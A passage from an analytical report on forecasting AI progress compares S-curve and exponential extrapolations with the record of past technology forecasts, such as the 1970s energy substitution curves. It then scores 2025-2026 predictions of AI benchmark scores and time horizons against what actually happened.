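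The 12-hour figure is uncertain because, as METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its suite had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. But even half that figure would be well above the ceiling. The 12-hour figure was also above METR's trend, so both sides of the dispute had curves that were too low. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, a seven-month doubling time gives about 4 hours for February 2026, and a four-month doubling time gives about 6.5 hours.

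Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which these results don't rule out. It treats an AI system's horizon as the product of its base ability and its reasoning ability, each with its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, growth looks exponential because a new technique takes off as the previous one levels off, and that growth ends if no new technique arrives. Their projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. They write that judging whether another breakthrough will come requires knowledge of the field.

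Testing that projection required longer tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The horizon has no upper limit, but models could already do nearly all the tasks METR used to measure it. In November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau by mid-2026 on tasks that a computer can mark, though a logistic curve would still be rising five months after its inflection point. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When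 METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

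## How well S-curve forecasts of past technologies did

Any rising curve gives a date for crossing a threshold, but a good fit to past scores is weak evidence that the date is right. Most AI benchmarks are too new for anyone to have tested forecasts made several years ahead. Older technologies have longer records, so researchers can compare what happened with what people predicted, or would have predicted from the data available at the time.

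### What counts as a hit

Suppose a forecaster predicts that a score will pass 90% in January 2028, with a 90% interval from September 2027 to March 2029, and the score passes 90% in August 2028. The forecast counts as a hit if the rule is that the actual date must fall within the interval. It could count as a miss if the rule is that the actual date must be close to the predicted one, because the prediction was seven months too early.

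| Rule | Result | What can inflate the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| The event happened | Hit | Waiting long enough, or predicting near-certainties |
| It happened within six months of the forecast date | Miss, by a month | A generous margin or a short horizon |
| It happened inside the stated interval | Hit | Very wide intervals |

Checking whether a forecaster's 90% intervals are well calibrated requires many forecasts. About 90% of the outcomes should fall inside them, and a share near 100% means the intervals are too wide. A single outcome inside its interval is weak evidence of a good forecast when the interval is as wide as the eight years that Pimpale and colleagues gave for RE-Bench.

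Many old forecasts can't be scored by any of these rules. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in past forecasts of ten years or more and found few, partly because the forecasts were often too imprecise to judge. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) proposes judging a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. This standard suits capability thresholds, where a forecast date six months too late may do far more harm than one six months too early. But nobody can observe what people would have decided without the forecast, so hit rates are still the main evidence.

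### Whether and when

The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. They named 100 innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. The funder Open Philanthropy (2017) considered this list perhaps the easiest part of the book to evaluate.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) assessed Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts of innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, meaning that the innovation had appeared by 2000. If "very likely" means a probability of 80% or more, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. But about 80% of their forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field.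 Albright argues that they did better there because computing power was already rising steadily and its cost falling in 1967, so forecasters could see which applications would become possible.

That is encouraging for AI, which depends on the same kind of trend. But the 80% is a hit rate under the first rule, with a deadline 33 years away. Innovations that arrived in 1970 and 1999 both counted as hits, so we can't use the figure to judge whether a benchmark forecast will be right to within a few months.

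In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) looked at nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short horizons were better than long ones. Yet forecasts drawn from experts had the highest number of events that happened. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

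They also found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late. But timing errors can only be measured for events that have happened, so the comparison leaves out predictions of events that never happened, which are the most extreme cases of predicting too early.

Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others, which Fye and colleagues could not explain from their data. Benchmark extrapolation is a quantitative method, usually applied to computing over short horizons, so these results support using it to predict when a score will be reached. They give less support for using it to predict whether the score can be reached. Having an expert check the tasks for faults may be a better way to answer that question than extrapolating any curve.

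### Tests of the curves themselves

The reviews above mix many methods. Other researchers have tested the S-curves specifically, by comparing several formulas on the same data.

Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, found 29 models in the literature and sorted them into three classes by when growth is fastest. Using artificial data, they tried to choose the best model by how well it fitted and how stable the fit was. They could identify a class of plausible models more easily than the single best one, so they combined forecasts from several. The combined forecasts tended to do better than their components. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, had reached a similar conclusion from a review of forecasting in general, and found that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complicated ones.

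Forecasts from different curves are easy to combine for a benchmark. In the earlier example of a score that rose from 20% to 50% in a year, the logit, probit and Gompertz curves reached 99% after 3.3, 2.8 and 5.0 years, an average of 3.7. If one of the three curves is right, the average is off by at most 1.3 years, while a forecaster who used only the logit curve could be off by 1.7 years, and one who used only the probit or Gompertz curve could be off by 2.2.

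Because Meade and Islam used simulated data, their finding about telling curves apart should hold for benchmarks too. Their data are a weaker guide to the size of errors in real forecasts, because real trends also change when someone invents a new method, as AI developers did with reasoning models.

Chen's 2005 thesis, *The Test of Technological Forecasting Models*, fitted curves to data on the spread of household goods in Japan and predicted the last five points of each series. The Fisher–Pry model did well on long series that reached 100%, and the Gompertz curve did well when growth was lopsided and the ceiling had been set correctly. A logistic curve with a ceiling that changes over time did better than either on most series. But a forecaster doesn't know in advance whether a series will reach 100%. And if a series has already flattened near 100%, its last five points are easy to predict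 because they hardly change.

MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, studied 25 technologies that were losing ground. Of four formulas, the Bass and logistic models were consistently the best, ahead of the Gompertz and log-logistic curves. Simpler methods did about as well:

- The average shape of all 25 declines, rescaled to the technology in question, gave forecasts in the same range as the two best models.
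- Managers with forecasting experience, recruited from a panel of 250 in the United Kingdom, predicted 12 of the series. Their pooled forecasts beat every formula when they saw the data as a table, but not when they saw a graph.
- A straight line through the last three points consistently matched or beat all the other methods over short horizons.

The share of benchmark tasks that AI models fail is also a declining series, and a logistic curve turned upside down is still logistic, so MacRae's result for the logistic model applies fairly directly to benchmarks. His result for the Gompertz curve may not, because that curve changes shape when flipped. The success of the straight line suggests that a forecaster who needs next quarter's score can ignore the S-shape in the middle of the scale, but not near the top.

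MacRae measured errors in the predicted share, so his study does not give a hit rate for dates.

### How much of the curve a forecaster needs to see

Chen's results depended on the ceiling, which a forecaster often has to estimate from an unfinished curve. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the uncertainty in such estimates by fitting about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated S-curve data and comparing the fitted ceilings with the true ones. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling is uncertain by less than 20% at a 90% confidence level. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence level as 95%.

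Knowing the ceiling to within 20% may be good enough for a market of unknown size, but it is nearly useless for a benchmark. A fitted ceiling of 90% could be anything from 72% to 108%, so you couldn't tell from the fit whether any tasks are faulty. Benchmark data also don't usually meet the rule's conditions. The typical 10-point miss that Ho and colleagues found is 20% of a score of 50%.

Modis, who had fitted logistic curves almost daily for 22 years, warned that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve too early and too low, and that noisy data make this worse. He compensated by fitting each series several times with different weights and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Later AI models passed Krakauer's fitted ceiling of 92% for GPQA Diamond, which is consistent with this bias.

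Even with that correction, Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. When two critics, Golden and Zantek, published this error, Modis replied that it was smaller than the expected error at 95% confidence, assuming 10% uncertainty in each data point. His reply would be more persuasive if he had given the interval with the original forecast, because anyone can find a wide enough interval afterwards.

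S-curve forecasts become more precise only slowly as data accumulate. In *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, Modis (2024) fitted a logistic curve to total energy use from 1860 to 2020. Although these data covered 62% of the curve, the ceiling was still uncertain by 14% and the midpoint by six years, at 90% confidence.

*Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) states that determining how long a technology takes to spread requires data from beyond the inflection point, where growth is fastest. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that by the time a fit is certain, most of the development has already happened and the forecast is of little use. This problem is smaller for benchmarks if someone can estimate the ceiling by inspecting the tasks. Once the ceiling is fixed, only the slope and level of the logit line remain to be estimated, and data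 from the lower half of the curve is enough for both. However, this depends on careful inspection, and the first estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were far too low.

### The energy forecasts of the 1970s

Marchetti and Nakicenovic's work on the world's energy supply is the most useful long-run test of S-curve forecasts, because they made explicit projections in the 1970s that can now be compared with several decades of outcomes.

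Marchetti and Nakicenovic had good reasons for confidence. They reported close fits in all of their roughly 300 examples. They also tested the model on held-out data by fitting it only to the years 1900 to 1920 and projecting it forward 50 years. The curves stayed close to the actual market shares through a depression and a world war. The largest error they discussed was about 7 percentage points, for natural gas, which had only 2% of the market in 1920. They wrote that the system absorbed disturbances without changing the trend, as though it had "a schedule, a will, and a clock".

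From this they predicted that coal would disappear relatively quickly and that, over the next 50 years, gas would dominate while solar energy and nuclear fusion would play a negligible role. For West Germany, they projected that oil would virtually vanish as a primary energy source by 2000, and they wondered whether cars would run on methanol or hydrogen instead.

German cars still ran on gasoline and diesel in 2000. The projections for the world were not much more accurate. *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) compared Marchetti's curves with the actual shares at the end of the century. The last column comes from Modis's 2024 study, which extrapolated from data up to 2020.

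| Source | Projected share, about 2000 | Actual share, about 2000 | Modis's estimate for 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 30% |
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% | 25% |
| Coal | 10% | about 25% | 27% |

Gas's market share was 1.2 logits below its projected level. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had found that a new energy source takes about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market, which is a rise of 0.046 logits a year. At that pace, gas was about 25 years behind the projection after roughly 25 years of forecasting. The projections came without intervals, so the interval rule can't be applied, but they missed by more than any reasonable margin.

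Official forecasts put nuclear capacity in the United States at 1,200 gigawatts by 2000. The actual figure was 81.5 gigawatts according to Smil (2006), in *Energy at the Crossroads*, and 98 according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, so the forecasts were at least 12 times too high. Marchetti and Nakicenovic's figure for nuclear power's share of the world's energy in 2000, 6%, was deliberately lower than governments' construction plans implied. That caution was wise, but it came from their judgment and not from a fitted curve. The rest of their nuclear curve came from the model and was much too high. At the usual pace, 6% in 2000 becomes about 15% in 2022, whereas Modis puts the 2022 share at 4%.

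The prediction about solar energy can't be scored because "negligible" is too vague. Modis's tables imply that solar supplied a little over 2% of the world's energy in 2022 and would supply about 4% in 2025. Marchetti's later version was easier to check. In 1987 he projected that solar energy and fusion, counted together as one new source, would reach 1% in the mid-2020s. Solar alone reached 1% a few years early, and fusion is not yet in use.

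#### Critics and defenders

The energy researcher Vaclav Smil argued in 2000 that Marchetti was wrong to think nothing could influence the energy system. In a passage that Devezas and colleagues quote, Smil wrote that many forces reshaped energy use after 1973, including the revival of coal, the troubles of nuclear power and the collapse of the Soviet Union, and that the shares of the main fuels became largely stable. *EETD energy forecasting*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory article on a review of long-range forecasts, similarly advises against assuming fixed laws of human behavior.

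By 2006 Smil had concluded that energy forecasts in general were worthless. But he agreed with Marchetti that new energy sources need decades to win a large share of the market. They disagreed about whether the pace is regular enough to predict when that will happen.

Defenders of the model first expected the deviations to disappear. According to Modis, researchers at Marchetti's former institute kept the model unchanged as late as 2002, although someone had pointed out the flattening in 1989 and its first signs date from the mid-1960s. Later defenders changed what they counted.

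Devezas and colleagues argued that the missing competitor was energy efficiency. If an economy produces 1.5 times as much per unit of energy as before, they divide each fossil fuel's share by 1.5 and assign the difference to efficiency. A fuel with a 45% share then gets 30%, and efficiency gets the other 15%. With this adjustment, they found that substitution had continued in a logistic pattern.

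World output per unit of energy rose by about 45% between 1970 and 2000. Dividing the actual shares for 2000 by 1.45 gives oil about 26%, almost exactly Marchetti's projection, but lowers gas to 17%, even further from the projected 52%. Efficiency gains made up much of the share that the curves had projected for gas. The adjustment may describe what happened well, but a government that had planned in 1979 for a world running mainly on gas would still have been wrong.

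Modis proposed a different fix. He declared the classic picture "unquestionably no longer valid", started again with data from 1965, and combined coal and oil into one competitor because both pollute heavily. Four of his five groups then followed straight lines. Devezas and colleagues had instead combined oil with gas because companies find, extract and transport them in similar ways. Both groupings are defensible, and someone who can choose the groups and the starting year after seeing the data will often find an arrangement that gives straight lines. A better test is whether the new lines predict later data. Modis made some predictions that can be checked, such as solar overtaking wind after 2024.

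Forecasters of AI scores can similarly restart a trend when reasoning models appear, split a benchmark into easy and hard parts, or remove tasks. Each change may be justified, but a forecast that failed before the change still counts as a failure.

Some of the problems with the energy forecasts can't occur on a benchmark. A task is either solved or unsolved, so no third competitor can take the predicted share, as happened with gas. The best score to date also can't fall, whereas coal's share can recover. A score can still stall for years, as the shares of the main fuels did. The most transferable lesson comes from the backtest. Marchetti and Nakicenovic's curves predicted 1920 to 1970 well and the next 25 years badly. The 50 years of agreement were a much weaker test than they seemed, because they all came from the history of a single system, which the two researchers already knew when they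 developed the model's rules.

### Published curves are mostly of substitutions that finished

The S-curve literature contains many smooth curves that run from a few percent to nearly 100%. These curves overstate how reliably an early trend continues, because researchers can only plot a complete substitution if the new technology replaced the old one.

Suppose 100 technologies each reach 5% of their markets, and 40 go on to take over while 60 stall or disappear. A researcher who collects only completed substitutions will find 40 good S-curves and no failures. A forecaster should give a new technology at 5% about a 40% chance of taking over, but one who relies on the published examples would put the chance close to 100%. Nobody seems to know what proportion of real technologies take over after reaching 5%.

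The published record covers unfinished as well as finished cases. Fisher and Pry included plastic replacing metal in cars, which was less than half complete, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic included nuclear power. According to Modis, Fisher and Pry also warned that some substitutions stop early because part of the market is "locked". Marchetti and Nakicenovic chose the examples they printed mainly for teaching, but reported that the fits were good in all the others too. MacRae says researchers have concentrated on the growth of new technologies and largely ignored the decline of old ones, for which he found usable data harder to obtain.

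The timing of the fit introduces a second bias. Someone who fits a curve to a finished substitution knows its ceiling, midpoint and slope from the data, while a forecaster working when the substitution is 5% complete knows none of them well. A close fit to a completed curve doesn't count as a hit under any of the rules, because it isn't a prediction. Modis has seen later data overturn excellent fits and the forecasts based on them.

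A benchmark on which scores never rose far is the counterpart of a failed technology. People tend to discuss a benchmark when models suddenly do well on it. Developers may stop reporting scores on one where progress has stalled or that nobody finds interesting, and then no one can tell whether progress would have resumed. To estimate how often scores rise from 5% to 90%, a researcher should track every benchmark released in some past period, including the abandoned ones.

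Selection bias is less serious for benchmarks in one respect, because a benchmark is more likely to saturate than a new product is to complete its S-curve. AI models improve on many kinds of task at once, and saturation doesn't depend on winning customers from a rival. This doesn't make the date of saturation any more certain.

A large test of diffusion curves on past technologies would help show how often they mislead forecasters. *Forecasting Technological Progress*, Lafond's review of a decade's work on the subject, lists a study of the curves' predictability as still in progress.

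### Error bars from many technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies. For each past date, they predicted later costs using only the data available at that date, then recorded the errors.

Their model assumes that costs fall exponentially on average but with random shocks that last. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

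y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is that year's shock, with standard deviation K. A forecast starts from the latest value and adds μ for each year ahead. An ordinary trend line treats a shock as temporary, so it expects the cost to return to the line. In this model a lucky breakthrough lowers the cost permanently. Farmer and Lafond found that it forecast better on average than a trend line, especially over short horizons.

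The size of the forecast error follows from two sources of uncertainty. Over τ years, independent shocks add up to a variance of τK². The forecaster also has to estimate μ from the average of m past yearly changes, which has a variance of K²/m. An error in μ repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes τ²K²/m. The total is

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

When there are few past data points, the second term dominates at long horizons, and the error grows almost in proportion to the number of years forecast.

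Most technologies have only 15 or 20 yearly figures, too few to test the formula on any one of them. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each forecast error by the size the model predicts and pooled the results. Errors from different technologies and horizons then followed nearly the same distribution. The model matched the observed errors only when they allowed shocks in successive years to be positively correlated, so that unusually fast progress tends to continue for a while. They did not model sudden changes in trend separately, but their data contain several, so the measured errors include the effect of those changes.

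The result is a probability for each future cost. Solar module prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that they would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) develops a similar method for experience curves, which relate cost to total production instead of time. The nearest equivalent for AI is a forecast based on training compute.

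Costs have no ceiling, so the model can't be applied to a percentage score directly. It can be applied to the logit, after a correction for faulty tasks. Suppose a benchmark's yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits and are independent. The typical forecast errors, in logits, are:

| Years ahead | With 3 past yearly changes | With 15 past yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
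| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

For a benchmark with three past changes, a forecast of 90% in four years would have a typical range of 78% to 96%.

These figures are probably too optimistic for a real benchmark. Three changes are far too few to estimate K, so the forecaster would have to estimate it from other benchmarks, much as Farmer and Lafond pooled data across technologies. Sampling error adds a further problem because the random walk wrongly carries it forward. If one model scores too high by luck, the next probably won't. This could distort the forecast substantially near 100%, where sampling error in logits is largest. The formula also leaves out any error in the ceiling.

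Pooling forecasts across benchmarks gives a weaker test than pooling them across technologies. Shocks to the price of solar modules are mostly unrelated to shocks to the price of hard drives, but one new AI model can raise the scores on thirty benchmarks in the same week. If all thirty scores land outside their 90% intervals, the forecaster may have made only one mistake, about that model. A fair test of the intervals would need forecasts from many different dates, spread over several generations of models.

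## How forecasts of AI benchmark scores turned out

A large group of people and a fitted curve both predicted some of the same AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025, so the two methods can be compared directly. But forecasts of benchmark scores rarely extend more than two years ahead, so they can't show how S-curves perform over decades.

### A survey of 421 forecasters

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of the year. Most of the 421 participants came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which analyzed the answers with the organizers, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group leaned toward expecting fast progress.

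The last two columns of the table show, in logits, how much the median forecaster expected each of the four percentage scores to rise and how much it actually rose.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.53 | 2.10 |
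| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – | – |

The Cybench forecast missed by 20 percentage points and the SWE-bench Verified forecast by only 7. Measured in logits, the two errors are proportionally about equal, because the median forecaster expected half the gain that occurred on Cybench and twice the gain that occurred on SWE-bench Verified.

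The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results from OpenAI's o3 model. Without o3 they were 55% and 2%, and some people answered the survey before its organizers updated the figures. Measured from 55%, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified still overestimated the gain, implying 1.79 logits when the actual gain was 1.24.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck, because forecasters underestimated the gain but started from an inflated score. That score, 24%, came from OpenAI's own test of o3. Epoch AI's tests, which determined the final result, put o3 at 18.7% at most. Adding the expected 0.75 logits to 18.7% gives only 33%.

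The OSWorld comparison is also uncertain, because a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks. According to the LessWrong post *Checking in on AI-2027*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the original benchmark and 36% on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, while OpenAI's Operator scored 38% and 31%, respectively. Each change is about a third of a logit, more than half the difference between the expected and actual gains in the table.

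#### The reasons forecasters gave

Only a few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI identified two likely mistakes in their explanations. Some called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Others thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected reasoning models to do well at coding and noted that developers work specifically to raise this score. Some also argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. But a logistic curve is steepest at 50%, and it rises about a fifth more slowly at 72% and less than half as fast at 88%.

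Forecasters could also have allowed for faulty tasks, which Epoch AI estimates make up 5–10% of the benchmark. With an effective ceiling of 90–95%, the same expected gain of 1.06 logits gives a forecast of 83–85% instead of 88%, which removes more than a third of the error. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks held scores to about 80%, because the models in its own tests had between them solved 87% of the problems.

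Forecasts of OSWorld scores depended on how people saw the tasks. Optimists considered them engineering problems that more effort would solve, while pessimists thought they required visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI points out that models can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface.

On RE-Bench, some people forecast scores above about 1.8, the average of the tasks' estimated maximums. They had probably not considered the ceiling. The median forecast was nearly perfect, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the outcome of 1.13 comes from one model on five of the seven tasks.

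#### How well the intervals did

About a third of the participants gave 80% intervals. These contained the outcome 87% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. The pooled rate was 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected from perfect calibration. This is evidence from only five events, though, because the nearly 700 intervals were checked against one outcome per benchmark.

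People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. Forecasters made larger errors on the survey's other questions. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Most forecasters also did not foresee the rise in OpenAI's biological risk rating.

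### Scoring the dated forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues forecast dates as well as scores, so both of the stricter rules for a hit apply. One requires the event to come within six months of the central date, and the other requires it to fall inside the stated interval.

#### Cybench

Their high-elicitation forecast predicted that Cybench scores would reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, contain the scores needed to check this. The table gives single-attempt scores, averaged over repeated runs of each task.

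| Model | Released | Score first published | Tasks run | Score after regrading, on 35 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 60% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 82% | 39 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93% | 37 | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | 35 | 100% |

The 82% in the survey matches the score Anthropic published for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 then passed 90% in February 2026, ten months before the forecast's central date and about two months before its interval began. The forecast missed under both rules, and it missed by more if another developer's model passed 90% earlier.

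In the February system card, Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.6, given 30 attempts at each task, solved 100% of the tasks it was tested on. That figure is not comparable with the forecast or the 93%, because a task counts as solved if any of the 30 attempts succeeds. A single-attempt score of 100% first appeared in the system card for Mythos Preview, dated April 7, 2026.

That card also corrected earlier scores, because Anthropic had found that its grading marked some successful attacks as failures. *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cybersecurity chapter, gives the new scores as 89% for Opus 4.5 and 100% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6, from February, is now the first model with a single-attempt score of 100%, but the date when a model first passed 90% stays the same. Because of the correction, the survey's outcome for Cybench also looks too low. If 89% and the starting score of 35%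 are both right, the median forecaster expected only about two-fifths of the actual gain.

Changing the set of tasks also affected scores. Opus 4.5 scored 79% on 37 tasks in the February card, so Anthropic has published three scores for this model (82%, 79% and 89%). The lowest and highest are 0.77 logits apart, which is more than four months of progress at the 2025 rate. A forecaster who took one score from each card could mistake the effect of different tasks for a change in the models' abilities.

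None of the cards covers all 40 tasks. If Opus 4.6 had failed every attempt at the three tasks Anthropic left out, its score on all 40 would have been 86%, and a perfect score on 35 tasks guarantees only 87.5% on the whole benchmark. But Anthropic left tasks out because of technical problems and, in February, lack of time, so models would be unlikely to fail all of them.

#### SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench

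Pimpale and colleagues forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% in March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February, almost the same as the best score at the end of 2025. Mythos Preview then scored 93.9% in April, according to *Overview*, an online summary of its system card. Scores therefore passed 90% a month after the central date, which counts as a hit under both rules.

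The score forecast for this benchmark was less accurate. The researchers predicted 87% for January 2026, when the best score was about 81%. The best score stayed flat for more than two months, then rose by about 1.3 logits with one model. The date they forecast would have seemed too early in March but very accurate in April.

The crossing may also overstate what the model can do. A score of 93.9% is close to the ceiling if 5% of the tasks are faulty and above it if 10% are. Part of the result could come from the model having seen the benchmark's code during training.

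For RE-Bench, the forecast date for matching human experts was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 by the end of 2025, about a year before the forecast date. The forecast was therefore a miss under the six-month rule but a weak hit under the interval rule.

One of the three 95% intervals therefore did not contain the actual score. With three independent, perfectly calibrated intervals, at least one would miss 14% of the time, so this one miss is weak evidence that the intervals were too narrow.

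### A doubling time that kept shrinking

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures time horizons for cybersecurity at 80% success. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

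AISI presents the exponential curve as a description of past results, not a prediction. A forecast based on it would have been far too late. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Getting from there to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which would happen around the start of 2029 with the first doubling time and in late summer 2027 with the second. But Mythos Preview, from April 2026, succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that AISI estimated would take experts eight hours or more.

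The February estimate did not depend on one unusual model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check measures how sensitive the fit is to the models already in it, but it can't be used to predict how the next model will perform.

The new horizons are uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight or more. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it probably hides some of the acceleration because newer models benefit more from extra tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on whole networks, where performance was still improving at that limit.

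### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked his own predictions and those of several other groups in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). According to Todd, superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

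Todd joined a forecasting panel called LEAP in August 2025. For FrontierMath, he predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models already scored 53% at the end of 2025. Both predictions were above the panel's average.

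Part of the FrontierMath forecast error comes from a change in the test. Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026, and the 94% score is almost certainly from the corrected version. If a third of the old problems were impossible, a model of the same ability would have scored about 63% on the old version, which is still nearly twice Todd's forecast.

Todd did better on METR's time horizon. Most forecasters expected the horizon at 80% success to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. Todd predicted 6 hours, which seemed on track in October.

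Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also didn't appreciate that going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. On the logit scale these are gains of 0.71 and 0.81, while going from 10% to 12% is a gain of only 0.20. Doublings are similar in size only at low scores, and going from 40% to 80% is a gain of 1.8. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

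His forecasts for FrontierMath illustrate the second mistake. GPT-5 scored 25% in August 2025. A straight line in logits from that score to his forecast of 97% in 2030 passes through a little over 50% at the end of 2026. He predicted 32% for that date, so he was assuming progress would be slow for 16 months and then speed up.

### Why the forecasts went wrong

Most of the errors were underestimates, a pattern that began before 2025. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores as of June 2022. They expected about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the result was about 50%. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022 for the following year. Pimpale and colleagues cite that work as one of the few earlier attempts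 to predict record scores instead of average ones.

Forecasts were also too low for measures that have no ceiling, so the ceiling at 100% is not the main reason for the underestimates. The survey's participants predicted only about half of the actual revenue, and forecasts of time horizons were usually too low.

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest exception to the pattern of forecasts underestimating AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a review by the scenario's own creators, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

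#### People and curves made similar mistakes

The survey and Pimpale and colleagues covered three of the same benchmarks. The curve's forecasts in the table are for January 2026.

| Benchmark | Survey median | Fitted curve | Outcome, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

Epoch AI attributes the low Cybench forecasts partly to participants who did not extrapolate. That was a mistake in method, but extrapolating would not have helped much, because the fitted curve was only four points closer to the actual score. On RE-Bench, participants' forecasts were much more accurate than the curve. The curve was fitted to scores that METR had obtained without much elicitation, whereas many participants expected developers to optimize for tasks of this kind.

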